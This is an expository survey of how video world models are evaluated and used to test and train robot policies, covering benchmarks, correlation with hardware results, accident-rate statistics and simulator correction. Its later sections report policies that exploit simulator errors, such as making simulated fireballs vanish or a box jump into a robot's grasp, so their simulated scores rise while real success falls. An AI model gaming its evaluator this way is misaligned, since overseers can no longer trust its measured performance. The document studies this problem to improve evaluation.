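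Fan and colleagues trained and checked the inverse dynamics model only on real footage, so they go too far in concluding that they can blame later failures on the generated videos. A slightly blurred or misshapen gripper could cause the model to recover the wrong actions even if the motion were right. Researchers could test this by passing real videos through a generator's encoder and decoder, which would add some of the generator's visual flaws but keep the motion, and then measuring how often the recovered actions still worked.

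*RoboWM-Bench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recovers actions from video in two ways. For videos of robots, it uses an inverse dynamics model. For videos of human hands, a program reconstructs the hand in three dimensions, places the robot's gripper midway between the tips of the thumb and index finger, and sets the gripper's opening to the distance between the thumb and the nearest fingertip. The robot then carries out the movements in a digital copy of the scene, which runs in a physics engine.

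On real videos of successful attempts, the hand-tracking method reproduced the success 97.1% of the time and the inverse dynamics model 95.7%. The inverse dynamics model had first trained on many movements from a physics engine, and a version trained only on real recordings succeeded 71.4% of the time. These checks also used real videos, so they have the same limitation as the one by Fan and colleagues.

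The generators did much better when they showed hands than when they showed robot arms. Wan 2.6, the strongest general model, succeeded in 70% of attempts to put an object on a plate when it showed a hand and 20% with a robot arm. For putting an object in a drawer, the figures were 80% and 0%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the generators' training data contain far more hands than robots, and observed that generated robot arms were more likely to change shape. Training NVIDIA's Cosmos further on 50 robot recordings per task raised its average success on the eight robot tasks from 5% to 47.5%.

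The benchmark also scores each step of a task, which helps locate the failure. When Veo 3.1 showed a hand putting something on a plate, the recovered movements always made contact with the object, but they lifted it in only 70% of attempts and placed it correctly in 30%. In one generated video, the object rose even though the fingers touched it without gripping it, and the same movements failed in the physics engine.

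PAI-Bench, a benchmark of visual plausibility, gave nearly the maximum score to videos from all the models. Having a robot carry out what a video shows can therefore expose a hallucinated success that a plausibility score misses, at least when the video shows an impossible grasp.

### Data source, planner and policy tester

In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested video generation models on tasks for a two-armed robot in RoboTwin 2.0, a physics-engine environment. They scored videos from 14 models with 16 measures, then tested six of the models as sources of training data and as planners. As a data source, each model generated 25 examples of a task to train a policy called π0.5. As a planner, each model produced actions that the robot carried out directly.

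| Model | Policy trained on its data: adjusting a bottle | Policy trained on its data: ringing a bell | Direct execution: adjusting a bottle | Direct execution: ringing a bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoW | 45% | 71% | 20% | 21% |
| Wan 2.2 | 15% | 41% | 12% | 20% |
| Vidar | 13% | 53% | 2% | 19% |
| RoboMaster | 7% | 68% | 8% | 20% |
| Genie Envisioner | 7% | 21% | 10% | 20% |
| TesserAct | 1% | 35% | 1% | 35% |

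Without training on these tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 2% of attempts with the bottle and 5% with the bell. After training on the benchmark's own recordings, it succeeded in 77% with the bottle and 66% with the bell. Data from RoboMaster and WoW led to slightly higher success rates than the recordings on the bell task, but no model's data came close to matching the recordings on the bottle task.

A model's usefulness also depended on how the team used it. After training on RoboMaster's data, π0.5 rang the bell 68% of the time, but executing RoboMaster's actions directly worked only 20% of the time. One possible reason is that π0.5 already had general robot skills and could learn from imperfect examples, whereas actions executed directly have to be right.

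The combined video score correlated at 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with usefulness as a data source and 0.360 with success in planning. The last two correlations appear to be based on the six models in the table, so even 0.600 could easily have arisen by chance. The figures fit the pattern in the other benchmarks but can't show how strong the relation is.

WorldArena does not distinguish failures caused by a bad video from failures caused by badly recovered actions. Its action component produces the robot's commands from the video model's internal activity instead of the finished images, so a video could show a good grasp while the robot receives commands for a poor one.

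The test of the third use, policy testing, is closer to what a safety engineer needs, because the simulator has to predict the results of a policy's actions. Shang and colleagues trained five versions of π0.5 on between 10% and 100% of the data and ran them in two simulators, CtrlWorld and Cosmos-Predict 2.5. An AI judge decided whether each attempt succeeded. Success rates in the physics engine correlated strongly with those in CtrlWorld and less strongly with those in Cosmos-Predict 2.5.

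Both simulators consistently gave higher success rates than the physics engine. Shang and colleagues suggest that the simulators had partly overfitted to successful examples, which would be a form of optimism bias, but a lenient judge could also have raised the rates. Even so, CtrlWorld may rank policies correctly.

### Choosing between predicted futures

An agent can also compare the predicted results of several plans, like the robot choosing how to push a mug, without recovering any actions from the videos. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *World-in-World*, tested this in a closed loop. One program proposes the plans, a converter turns each one into the input that the simulator accepts, and another program chooses the best plan from the predicted videos:

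$$m^{\star}=\arg\max_{m}\; S\!\left(\hat A^{(m)},\hat O^{(m)}\mid o,g\right)$$

Here $\hat A^{(m)}$ is plan number $m$, $\hat O^{(m)}$ is the predicted video, $o$ is the current image, $g$ is the goal and $S$ is the score. The converter makes it possible to compare very different models because it can express a plan to turn left as a sentence, a camera path or a low-level command.

In one task, the agent has to identify an object that is partly hidden or visible only from an awkward angle. A vision-language model alone was right 50.3% of the time. With predictions from Runway Gen4, it was right 64.8% of the time and needed an average of 4.1 steps instead of 6.2. In another task, the agent has to find the place where someone took a photograph. Alone, it succeeded in 35.4% of 144 attempts, and with a further-trained version of Wan 2.1 it succeeded in 45.1%.

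The other two tasks are answering questions about a building and moving objects with a robot arm. Zhang and colleagues report that simulators improved the agents' results on all four tasks. They also found that high visual quality did not guarantee success, and that how closely the predicted video followed the planned action mattered more. Further training on recordings of actions and their results helped more than switching to a better video generator.

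Because the actions come from the proposed plans, a faulty inverse dynamics model can't affect the result. Comparing the same agent with and without a simulator also shows how much the predictions help. But when the agent fails, the cause may be a bad prediction, a lack of good plans or a bad choice between them. Giving the agent the true future images from the physics engine would help identify the cause, because any remaining failures couldn't be due to bad predictions.

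### When a physics engine decides

RoboWM-Bench, WorldArena and World-in-World all run the actions in conventional physics simulators, which makes the tests inexpensive and repeatable. But if the simulator's friction is wrong, the test can fail a good video or pass a bad one.

Jiang and colleagues checked for this by recording ten successful and ten failed attempts at each task with a real arm and replaying the commands in the digital copy of the scene. They report that each replay had the same outcome as the real attempt. This is good evidence for their robot tasks, but it probably doesn't cover towel folding, one of their hand tasks, which is much harder to simulate.

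*WorldArena 2.0* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) ranked six models by average success on each of three platforms, which were the physics-engine environments RoboTwin and LIBERO and a real two-armed robot that had to pour water and wipe a table. The rankings from the two physics engines had a correlation of 0.77. Their correlations with the real robot's rankings were lower, at 0.35 for RoboTwin and 0.52 for LIBERO.

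None of these correlations is statistically significant with six models. The tasks also differed between platforms, so errors in the physics engines may not be the main reason for the weak agreement. Still, the results give an engineer little reason to choose a model for a real robot by its success in a physics engine. As a planner, CogVideoX succeeded in 8% and 16% of attempts at the two RoboTwin tasks, but in 50% of attempts at one real task and 0% at the other.

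Scores for physics in the videos carried over better from RoboTwin to the real robot, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two rankings of 12 models. A model's usefulness can therefore change a great deal even if its rank for video physics stays the same.

Shang and colleagues also extended some of the models to predict touch sensor readings, and tested them in another physics engine. Wan 2.2 predicted touch best. It inserted an HDMI plug successfully every time, compared with 20% for a robot policy without a video model, but it never lifted a bottle, which that policy did 80% of the time.

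### How rare such tests are

*Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 160 benchmarks from 2017 to 2026. Of these, 113 measure whether an agent completes its task, and 43 score predictions or generated videos without acting on them. Only four turn predictions into executed actions: WorldSimBench, World-in-World, RoboWM-Bench and WorldArena.

The survey counts a benchmark in this last group only if it converts a prediction into actions, carries them out and scores the result. WoW-World-Eval does all three but is missing from the group, so at least five benchmarks qualify.

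Jena and colleagues also looked for benchmarks that compare agents using predictions with policies that go straight from images and instructions to actions. They counted a comparison as explicit only if the benchmark itself ran both kinds under the same conditions and reported the results side by side. They found 11 explicit comparisons and 11 partial ones. The other 138 benchmarks made no such comparison.

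Eleven is probably too high. At least six of the eleven are tests of physical, causal or social reasoning from 2019 to 2022, before policies of the second kind were common, so they probably could not have included one. However, the survey counts WorldArena as only a partial comparison, although WorldArena ran π0.5 and six video-based planners on the same two tasks. After training on the benchmark's recordings, π0.5 scored 77% on the bottle task, against 20% for the best planner, and 66% on the bell task, against 35%.

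## Robot policies tested in a simulator and then on hardware

A company developing a robot usually has several versions of its policy and wants to know which works best and how often it will fail. Researchers test whether a video simulator can predict this by running the same policies in the simulator and on a real robot, then comparing the success rates.

### Eight policies in the Veo simulator

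In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski and colleagues tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. Their simulator was the version of Veo 2 that they had trained further on robot recordings, with its four camera views.

The team prepared 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The objects, their positions and the background varied, and some instructions contained spelling mistakes or were in Spanish. For each combination, the simulator received the first images from the robot's four cameras, and the policy then acted in closed loop for eight seconds. People marked each video as a success or a failure. The team also ran the combinations on real robots. These runs and later tests in altered scenes took more than 1,600 trials on hardware.

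The simulator ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. The team measured the agreement in two ways. One was the Pearson correlation, the usual measure of how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, $y_i$ is the predicted one, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages. The other measure was the mean maximum rank violation, which concerns only the order of the policies:

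$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,|x_i-x_j|\cdot\mathbb{1}\left[(y_i<y_j)\neq(x_i<x_j)\right]$$

For each policy, this metric looks at the pairs that the simulator puts in the wrong order and records the largest real difference in success rate as that policy's violation. It then averages the violations over all policies, so swapping two very different policies raises the average more than swapping two similar ones. Suppose policies A, B and C really succeed 80%, 60% and 50% of the time, and the simulator predicts 50%, 30% and 35%. The simulator has swapped B and C, whose real success rates differ by 10 points, so the violations are 0 for A and 0.10 each for B and C, and the average is 0.07.

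Neither the correlation nor the rank violation penalises predictions that are consistently too low. If the simulator had predicted 40%, 30% and 25%, half the real rates, the correlation would be 1 and the rank violation 0.

The real-world ranking of policies with similar success rates is also uncertain. If each policy attempted each combination once, a policy that succeeded half the time would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

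This simulator underestimates how often policies succeed, whereas other simulators tend to overestimate it. Choromanski and colleagues point to its remaining weaknesses, including contact with small objects and objects that appear from nowhere. A simulator that predicts too many failures can still miss safety risks. If the simulated gripper drops a knife that the real one would hold, the video never shows what the robot would do with the knife.

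### Altered scenes

The team then tested scenes unlike those in the training data. An image editor changed the overhead camera image according to a written description, and another version of Veo 2 generated the other three views to match. The team rebuilt the altered scenes with real objects and ran five of the policies in them.

The four kinds of change were a coloured cloth as the background, a small soft toy on the table, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes, the simulator predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object most. The predictions largely matched the real trials, with a correlation of 0.86 and a rank violation of 0.06, although the predicted success rates were again too low. If that correlation is based on only the four kinds of change, unrelated numbers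 would produce one at least as strong, positive or negative, about 14% of the time.

The simulator also compared the five policies well when the change was a cloth or a toy. Tests with unfamiliar objects were less informative because every policy did badly on them. The videos suggested a reason, since the best policy often reached for a familiar object instead, such as a banana when it was told to put a pink brush in a bowl.

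### Searching for dangerous behaviour

Choromanski and colleagues also used edited scenes to look for behaviour that would be too risky to provoke on a real robot. They generated pairs of images and requests, and had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro discard the unsuitable ones. To be kept, a scene had to contain a hazard and either some ambiguity or a person within reach, and the safe action had to depend on both the image and the request. For example, a request to pick up "the bottle" might come with a picture of several bottles, one of them unsafe to handle.

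The team left out obviously dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a filter could block them without any simulation.

Besides the laptop closed on a pair of scissors, the search found a scene in which the simulated gripper touched a person's hand as it reached for a block. The instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" The team also recreated this scene with props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

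These cases show that the search can find real problems, and a single confirmed case is enough to show that a policy needs fixing. But the study doesn't report how often the simulator showed danger where the real robot would have acted safely, or how often it missed real dangers.

Dangers that the simulator misses are much harder to measure. Suppose a policy would act dangerously in 20 of 1,000 scenes, and the simulator shows 10 of them. An engineer who recreates those 10 on hardware will confirm every one and may conclude that the simulator works perfectly. The other 10 are among the 990 scenes that looked harmless in simulation, so only one in 99 of those would reveal a missed danger. Checking them also means putting a real robot in scenes that might be dangerous.

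### Familiar and unfamiliar policies

An early version of the WorldGym simulator shows how much the errors can depend on the policy. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) compared the simulator's predictions with results from the LIBERO physics engine, not with a real robot. The AI model GPT-4o judged whether each simulated attempt succeeded.

The researchers tested OpenVLA, a policy that had produced some of the simulator's training data. They then added random noise to its actions to create less familiar behaviour.

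| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the video simulator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Long | 47% | 16% |
| OpenVLA with slight noise, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| OpenVLA with moderate noise, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| OpenVLA with heavy noise, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the video simulator preserves rankings. It does so among the four groups of tasks and among the three noise levels, but not between the normal policy and the noisy ones. Averaged over the four groups, the normal policy succeeded 67% of the time in LIBERO and 42% in the video simulator, while the slightly noisy policy succeeded 9% of the time in LIBERO and 50% in the video simulator. Choosing a policy by its score in the video simulator would therefore mean choosing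 the one that did much worse in LIBERO. The video simulator's scores have wide margins of error, so the reversal could be chance, but they still don't show the normal policy's 58-point lead in LIBERO.

The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator adjusted to familiar policies may misrank a policy that gets into new situations or exploits the simulator's errors. This is likely to happen when a company tries a new kind of policy, which is also when it most needs a reliable test.

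The later version compares simulated results with those of real robots. In *WorldGym*, Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues report that the two are highly correlated and rank the policies in the same order. The test has 17 tasks with ten starting images each and takes the real success rates from earlier published trials, according to *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), which reuses it.

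According to Paper Notes' *WorldGym*, a summary of the paper, OpenVLA succeeded in 70.6% of real attempts and 67.4% of simulated ones, Octo in 20.0% and 23.8%, and RT-1-X in 18.5% and 15.5%. The average difference between real and simulated success rates is 3.3 points, much smaller than in the early version. The difference between Octo and RT-1-X on hardware is small enough to be due to chance, so the only clear result about ranking is that OpenVLA is better than the other two. The correlation across individual tasks was 0.78, so errors on single tasks were larger than the differences between the averages. Quevedo and colleagues still describe realistic interaction with objects as a challenge.

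### A simulator that receives the policy's internal activity

*WorldEval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested four policies on five tasks, with 40 attempts per task and more than 1,000 real trials in total. On three of the tasks, it also compared its video simulator with a physics engine. The video simulator had an average correlation of 0.94 with the real results and a rank violation of 0.04, compared with 0.41 and 0.26 for the physics engine. The result is promising for video, but each correlation is based on only four policies.

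Unlike the other simulators, which receive the robot's commands, WorldEval receives the policy's internal activity just before the policy produces them. Li and colleagues found that this worked better than two ways of encoding the commands. But the internal activity may reveal which policy is acting, and a simulator that had learned to recognise a good policy could show it succeeding without predicting the effects of its movements. Testing policies that were not in the training data would help rule this out.

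Li and colleagues also describe WorldEval as a safety detector, based on one example. A real robot unexpectedly raised both arms, and the video generated for that policy collapsed into a mosaic. A collapsed video may warn that the input is unusual, but it would not reveal a familiar movement that is dangerous in a particular scene, such as closing a laptop with scissors on it.

### Predicting individual attempts

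In *1X World Model* (2025), the humanoid robot maker 1X measures how often its simulator correctly predicts whether an individual attempt will succeed, which it calls "alignment". Guessing would score 50%. On a task of moving objects between shelves, the simulator was right 63% of the time after training on data from that task, and 71% after the company added data from another task.

Even this modest accuracy can be enough for choosing a policy. 1X reports that a simulator with 70% accuracy picks the better of two policy versions 90% of the time if their real success rates differ by 15 points. If the simulator's errors are independent and equally likely for real successes and real failures, the difference in simulated success rates is only 6 points, and picking the better version 90% of the time takes about 230 simulated attempts per version.

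The same simulator would be almost useless for measuring how often a good policy fails. A policy that fails 1% of the time on hardware would appear to fail about 30% of the time in the simulator, because the simulator would turn 30% of the successes into failures.

1X found that failures recorded while a policy controlled the robot were essential for training the simulator. Without these failures, objects in the generated videos moved into positions where they were easier to grasp. Failures that people staged by remote control were less useful because they had obvious biases and did not help the simulator recognise the harder failures that policies produce.

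In another example, the simulator started from camera images that gave it no information about a mug. The real robot grasped the mug, but the simulator's video showed the robot's hand closing on empty space. The video would have looked just as harmless if the missing object had been a child's hand.

### Which video measures identify a good simulator?

Running policies on real robots is expensive, so developers would like to identify good simulators from their videos. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that many benchmarks give too much weight to output quality and too little to whether a simulator can test policies reliably.

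*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the connection directly. Its benchmark, WMBench, contains 2,989 recordings of real robots doing eight kinds of task. A person controlled the robot in about half of the recordings, and a policy controlled it in the rest. More than 100 teams entered simulators in a public challenge based on the benchmark.

The analysis covers 324,000 short segments sampled from the teams' entries, which Ma and colleagues call simulated rollouts. A complete attempt at a task joins 20 to 30 segments in closed loop, so there were roughly 11,000 to 16,000 complete attempts. People scored each complete attempt 3 for the right outcome in a good video, 2 for the right outcome in a flawed video, 1 for the wrong outcome in a good video and 0 for the wrong outcome in a bad one.

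The team then compared each entry's score with automatic measures of its videos.

| Video measure | What it checks | Correlation with people's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | Objects keep their appearance | 0.88 |
| Perspectivity | Size, lighting and overlap fit a three-dimensional scene | 0.86 |
| Instruction following | The robot does the right thing to the right object | 0.84 |
| Semantic alignment | Written descriptions of the real and generated videos match | 0.11 |
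| Interaction quality | Contact, force and friction look right | −0.11 |
| Photometric consistency | Surface textures stay stable | −0.42 |
| Background consistency | The background stays stable | −0.45 |

Ma and colleagues explain the last two results by noting that a still video has a perfectly stable background but doesn't reflect the robot's actions. This may not fully explain them, since both measures already penalize too little movement. The result for interaction quality is more troubling for safety. An AI judge scores interaction quality, and the team concludes that such judges can't yet assess physical realism well enough to rank simulators.

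Some of the high correlations are partly an artifact of human grading, because people gave more points to better-looking videos even when the outcome was the same. The score also gives false successes and false failures equal weight, so a high average does not show that a simulator rarely predicts success when the real robot fails.

The team trained an AI judge on the human scorers' ratings so that it could replace them. On more than 5,000 videos, the judge gave the same score as people 87.8% of the time and was within one point 99.2% of the time, which Ma and colleagues call near-perfect agreement. However, a one-point error can turn a 1 into a 2, which changes a wrong outcome into a right one.

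The team also compared ways of giving a simulator the robot's actions. On a measure of how closely the arm followed its real path, a version of Wan 2.1 scored 0.16 when it received the actions through attention and 0.35 when it received them as images aligned with the camera view. This supports the idea that GE-Sim 2.0 did well in Duan and colleagues' tests partly because it draws the gripper's intended positions into the picture.

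### Why a correct ranking is not enough

Reported correlations with real results are even higher for newer simulators. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena, a public ranking based on real robots, across eight policies. Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* reports 0.95, also across eight policies, based on human ratings of the robot's progress in 1,450 simulated rollouts.

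A simulator's predictions can correlate highly with hardware results and still have large errors. Suppose four policies succeed 10%, 40%, 60% and 90% of the time on hardware, and a simulator predicts 20%, 30%, 70% and 80%. Every prediction is wrong by 10 points, but the order is right and the correlation is 0.94. The correlation is high because the policies' success rates differ so widely. A developer choosing between two policies that succeed 88% and 90% of the time would learn much less from this simulator.

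A hospital considering a delivery robot needs to know how often it will injure someone. Knowing that it is safer than four other robots is not enough, because all five might be too dangerous.

Serious accidents should also be rare, which makes their rate hard to measure. If a robot completes $n$ independent trials without an accident, the 95% upper limit on its accident rate is approximately

$$p_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

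After 1,600 trials without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about one in 530. At that rate, a robot doing 100 jobs a day would have an accident about every five days. Supporting a claim of at most one accident in 100,000 jobs would take about 300,000 accident-free trials.

A simulator could run 300,000 rollouts, and if none showed an accident, that would support an upper limit of one accident in 100,000 rollouts. This assumes that the simulator shows every accident that would really happen. If it shows only one in ten, the limit rises to one in 10,000. The assumption matters because ICAT (Lai et al.) found that video generators usually left out the documented accident even after showing the action that causes it.

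False alarms are also a problem. If a simulator produced a false accident once in every 1,000 rollouts and the real rate were one in 100,000, then 300,000 rollouts would contain about 300 false accidents and about three real ones.

### Correcting a simulator with real trials

A simulator doesn't have to be accurate to be useful if engineers can measure its errors. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine many simulated trials with a few real ones. Their method, SureSim, starts with a random sample of the situations in which the robot will work. The policy attempts all of them in the simulator and a randomly chosen few on the real robot. The average difference between the paired results then corrects the simulated average:

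$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i-f_i\right)$$

Here $f_i$ is the simulated score in situation $i$ and $Y_i$ is the real one, both between 0 and 1. The first $n$ situations were tested both in simulation and on hardware, and $N$ is the number of additional simulations.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of 1,000 simulated situations. The team also runs the real robot in 50 of them, where it succeeds 76% of the time in reality and 62% in the simulator. The simulator's success rate is 14 points too low in those 50, so the team adds 14 points to the 60% and gets a corrected estimate of 74%. If the simulator were too optimistic, the same calculation would lower the estimate.

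SureSim also gives a range that contains the true average with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee holds even when there are few trials and the simulator is inaccurate, though a poor simulator makes the range wider.

The width depends on how much the paired differences vary. A simulator that is always 14 points too low is easy to correct, but it is harder to correct one that is right on average and often wrong about individual situations. Simulation helps only if the differences vary less than the real results do.

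Badithela and colleagues tested the method with a physics engine and a real arm that picked up toy food and other objects. In one experiment, they used 60 objects in both settings and up to 700 more in simulation. The correlation between paired results was 0.72, and adding simulation narrowed the range from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. The team estimated that this reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by over 25%. For another policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was just over 20%. Simulation gave no benefit when the correlation was about zero.

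The method should also work with a video simulator, but how much it would save is unknown. Badithela and colleagues call for measurements of how well video simulators predict the results of paired trials. Choromanski and colleagues ran the same scenes in the simulator and on the robot, so their data could be used to measure this. But the correlations they report compare average success rates, which can agree well even when many individual predictions are wrong.

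Individual predictions might not yet be accurate enough to make the estimate more precise. 1X's simulator was right 70% of the time on the shelf task. At that accuracy, if half the real attempts succeed and the simulator wrongly predicts success as often as it wrongly predicts failure, the paired differences between real and simulated results would have a variance of 0.30, compared with 0.25 for the real results alone. Adding the simulator would then make the estimate less precise. Averaging several simulated runs for each real trial, as Badithela and colleagues did, could reduce that variance.

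Rare accidents remain hard to assess even with a good simulator. If a robot injures someone in one attempt out of 1,000, 60 real trials have a 94% chance of including no injuries. Comparing those trials with their simulated counterparts could give the same result for a simulator that predicts every injury and one that predicts none. Running more simulations doesn't solve this, because only real trials reveal the simulator's errors.

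Engineers can learn more from each real trial by scoring near misses. SureSim accepts any score between 0 and 1, so they could score how close the gripper came to a dummy hand instead of waiting for it to hit one. They could then check whether the simulator gets distances right, but a hospital couldn't use an average distance to predict how many people the robot will injure.

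## Agents trained inside simulators

Training a policy in a simulator, unlike testing it there, changes how the robot behaves. The theory predicts that training will favour actions whose results the simulator overrates. A well-known early example comes from a video game.

*World Models*, a 2018 paper by Ha and Schmidhuber unrelated to the 2026 survey of the same name, describes an agent that played a scenario from the shooter game Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute.

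"World Models" (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) first recorded 10,000 games of VizDoom in which the player moved at random. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next compressed picture and whether the player would die. A tiny policy with 1,088 parameters then trained entirely on these predictions before playing the real game.

In early experiments, the policy found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all in some games. It could also sometimes make a forming fireball vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the policy received the prediction network's internal state as well as the predicted picture, which made it easier to find movements that disturbed the predictions.

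To remedy this, they made the simulator less predictable. The network predicts a range of possible next pictures, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice among them is. The table shows average scores for policies trained at five temperatures, with the real scores averaged over 100 games.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
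| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The policy trained at the lowest temperature survived almost the full minute in the simulator but only about five and a half seconds in the real game. An agent moving at random survived slightly longer, for 210 time steps, or about six seconds. Choosing among the five policies by simulated score would have selected the one that did worst in the real game.

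Exploitation explains only part of this gap. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the policy did, so it could survive without learning to dodge or exploiting the simulator's errors. Raising the temperature made the simulation more random, which brought the fireballs back and made the predictions harder to manipulate, but too much randomness made the simulated game so hard that the policy learned less. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best setting by testing the policies in the real game, which is easy in Doom but much harder with a robot.

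### Exploits on robots

Simulators have improved greatly since then, but *RENEW* (2026) still calls model exploitation the central vulnerability of training in a learned model. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues encountered this problem in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), when they trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it. They first trained the simulator on 16.5 hours of recordings in which the robot handled objects without a fixed task, then trained the policy from scratch inside the simulator.

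The policy learned two tricks. In one, the robot moved its hand into the lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In the other, the hand stayed well away from the box, which moved towards it as if pulled.

To repair the simulator, the team ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, where the box cannot move without contact, and recorded what those movements actually did. The team then trained the simulator further on the original recordings and all the new ones, and repeated the process. Seven rounds added 4.4 hours of recordings, about a fifth of the final total. People also explored the simulator with a virtual reality headset to find situations it predicted badly.

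In the repaired simulator, the box stayed where it was during the same movements. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, while a policy that only copied demonstrations lifted it in 7. Amigo and colleagues give no success rate for a policy trained before the repairs, so it's unclear how much the repairs helped.

The approach is presented as a way to train without risking hardware damage or unsafe behaviour, but the repair involves running policies on a real robot because they are known to be wrong. This is reasonable when the robot is reaching for a box, but it would be much harder to justify if the policy had learned in simulation to move through a person's arm.

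In another experiment, they tested how much simulator quality matters by using the same training method in a smaller, less accurate simulator, where a cube sometimes appeared from nowhere. Policies trained there failed in all 30 attempts across three real robots, while policies trained in the full simulator succeeded in 26 of 30.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *A Case of Mistaken Identity* because they repaired one kind of error in an existing simulator and measured the effect on hardware. The simulator, Prophet, was built to train robot policies by reinforcement learning. It showed the arm moving as commanded but often showed the object behaving as it would have after a different action.

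To measure this, the team started from one situation and simulated five actions: the demonstrated one and four altered versions, such as holding still or doing the opposite with the gripper. For each altered action $t$, they compared the predicted change in the picture, $\hat\Delta_t$, with the correct changes $\Delta_c$ for all four altered actions, using a physics engine as the reference. Both kinds of change are relative to the demonstrated action. The margin is

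$$m_t=\cos(\hat\Delta_t,\Delta_t)-\max_{c\neq t}\,\cos(\hat\Delta_t,\Delta_c)$$

where the cosine is 1 for changes in exactly the same direction. A positive margin means that the prediction resembles the outcome of its own action more than that of any other. Prophet's average margin was 0.016, so it barely distinguished between the outcomes.

The repair trains extra parameters, 0.06% of the network's total, by comparing actions that start from the same situation. CureWM uses a similar comparison. Zhou and colleagues turn the extra parameters on during the early steps of noise removal, which determine what happens in the video, and off during the last steps, which determine how it looks. The average margin rose to 0.112 with almost no loss of picture quality.

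The team then trained policies in the original and repaired simulators and ran them on a real robot, with 50 trials in each of four scenes. The operator did not know which policy was running. The success rate was 46.0% with the original simulator and 76.5% with the repaired one, and it improved in all four scenes. With 200 trials per simulator, chance variation between trials can't explain a difference that large.

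### Gains in the simulator, losses on the robot

Errors in a simulator can also make a policy worse than it was before training. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compared a baseline simulator, trained on six hours of people demonstrating tasks, with the PlayWorld simulator, trained on up to 30 hours of a robot playing with objects. During play, a vision-language model proposed tasks and a robot policy attempted them, sometimes overnight with nobody present. The robot's play produced many missed grasps, slips and collisions, which careful demonstrations rarely contain.

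In a comparison using six hours of each kind of data, play reduced the error in predicted images by about 2% for successful attempts and about 18% for missed grasps. Simulators trained on human recordings often predicted familiar outcomes instead, and their most common failure was hallucinated success.

The researchers then took policies trained on 5 to 10 demonstrations and improved them by reinforcement learning in each simulator. They tested each version in 20 trials on the real robot and report real-world gains of up to 65% with PlayWorld. Training in the baseline simulator helped less and became unstable. The policy began to exploit failures that the simulator did not capture, and its success on the real robot fell.

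In several of Yin and colleagues' baseline runs, policies learned actions that scored well in the simulator but made no sense in reality, yet these policies often still worked well on the real robot. Yin and colleagues suggest that the policies had learned these actions for situations that never arose on the real robot. If so, finding that a policy exploits its simulator is not enough to show that it will fail on hardware.

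Long training was a more consistent problem. Small errors in depth or contact can turn a near miss into a simulated success, and longer training gradually shifted policies towards such cases. Their simulated scores kept improving while their success on the real robot declined. The team recommends testing on the real robot during training and stopping early, or keeping the policy close to its original behaviour. Some randomness in the predictions also made policies more robust, as Ha and Schmidhuber had found in Doom.

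### Limiting the effect of false rollouts

Two other projects change the training itself so that false rollouts do less damage. Both improve OpenVLA-OFT, a robot policy that starts with one demonstration per task. The policy makes a group of attempts in the simulator, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

WoVR, by Jiang and colleagues, uses several safeguards. Its simulator always receives the first image of the episode along with the most recent frames, which keeps the scene from drifting. Some rollouts start just before the point where the policy usually fails. WoVR also updates the simulator as the policy changes. The simulator first learns from 1,500 attempts by the original policy. After some training, the improved policy makes another 1,000 attempts outside the simulator, and the simulator learns from those too.

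The table gives success rates on two groups of LIBERO tasks, where a physics engine takes the place of the real world.

| Version | Spatial | Object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training in the simulator | 63.6% | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| No update, 1,500 attempts by the original policy | 75.4% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
| No update, 2,500 attempts by the original policy | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.5% |
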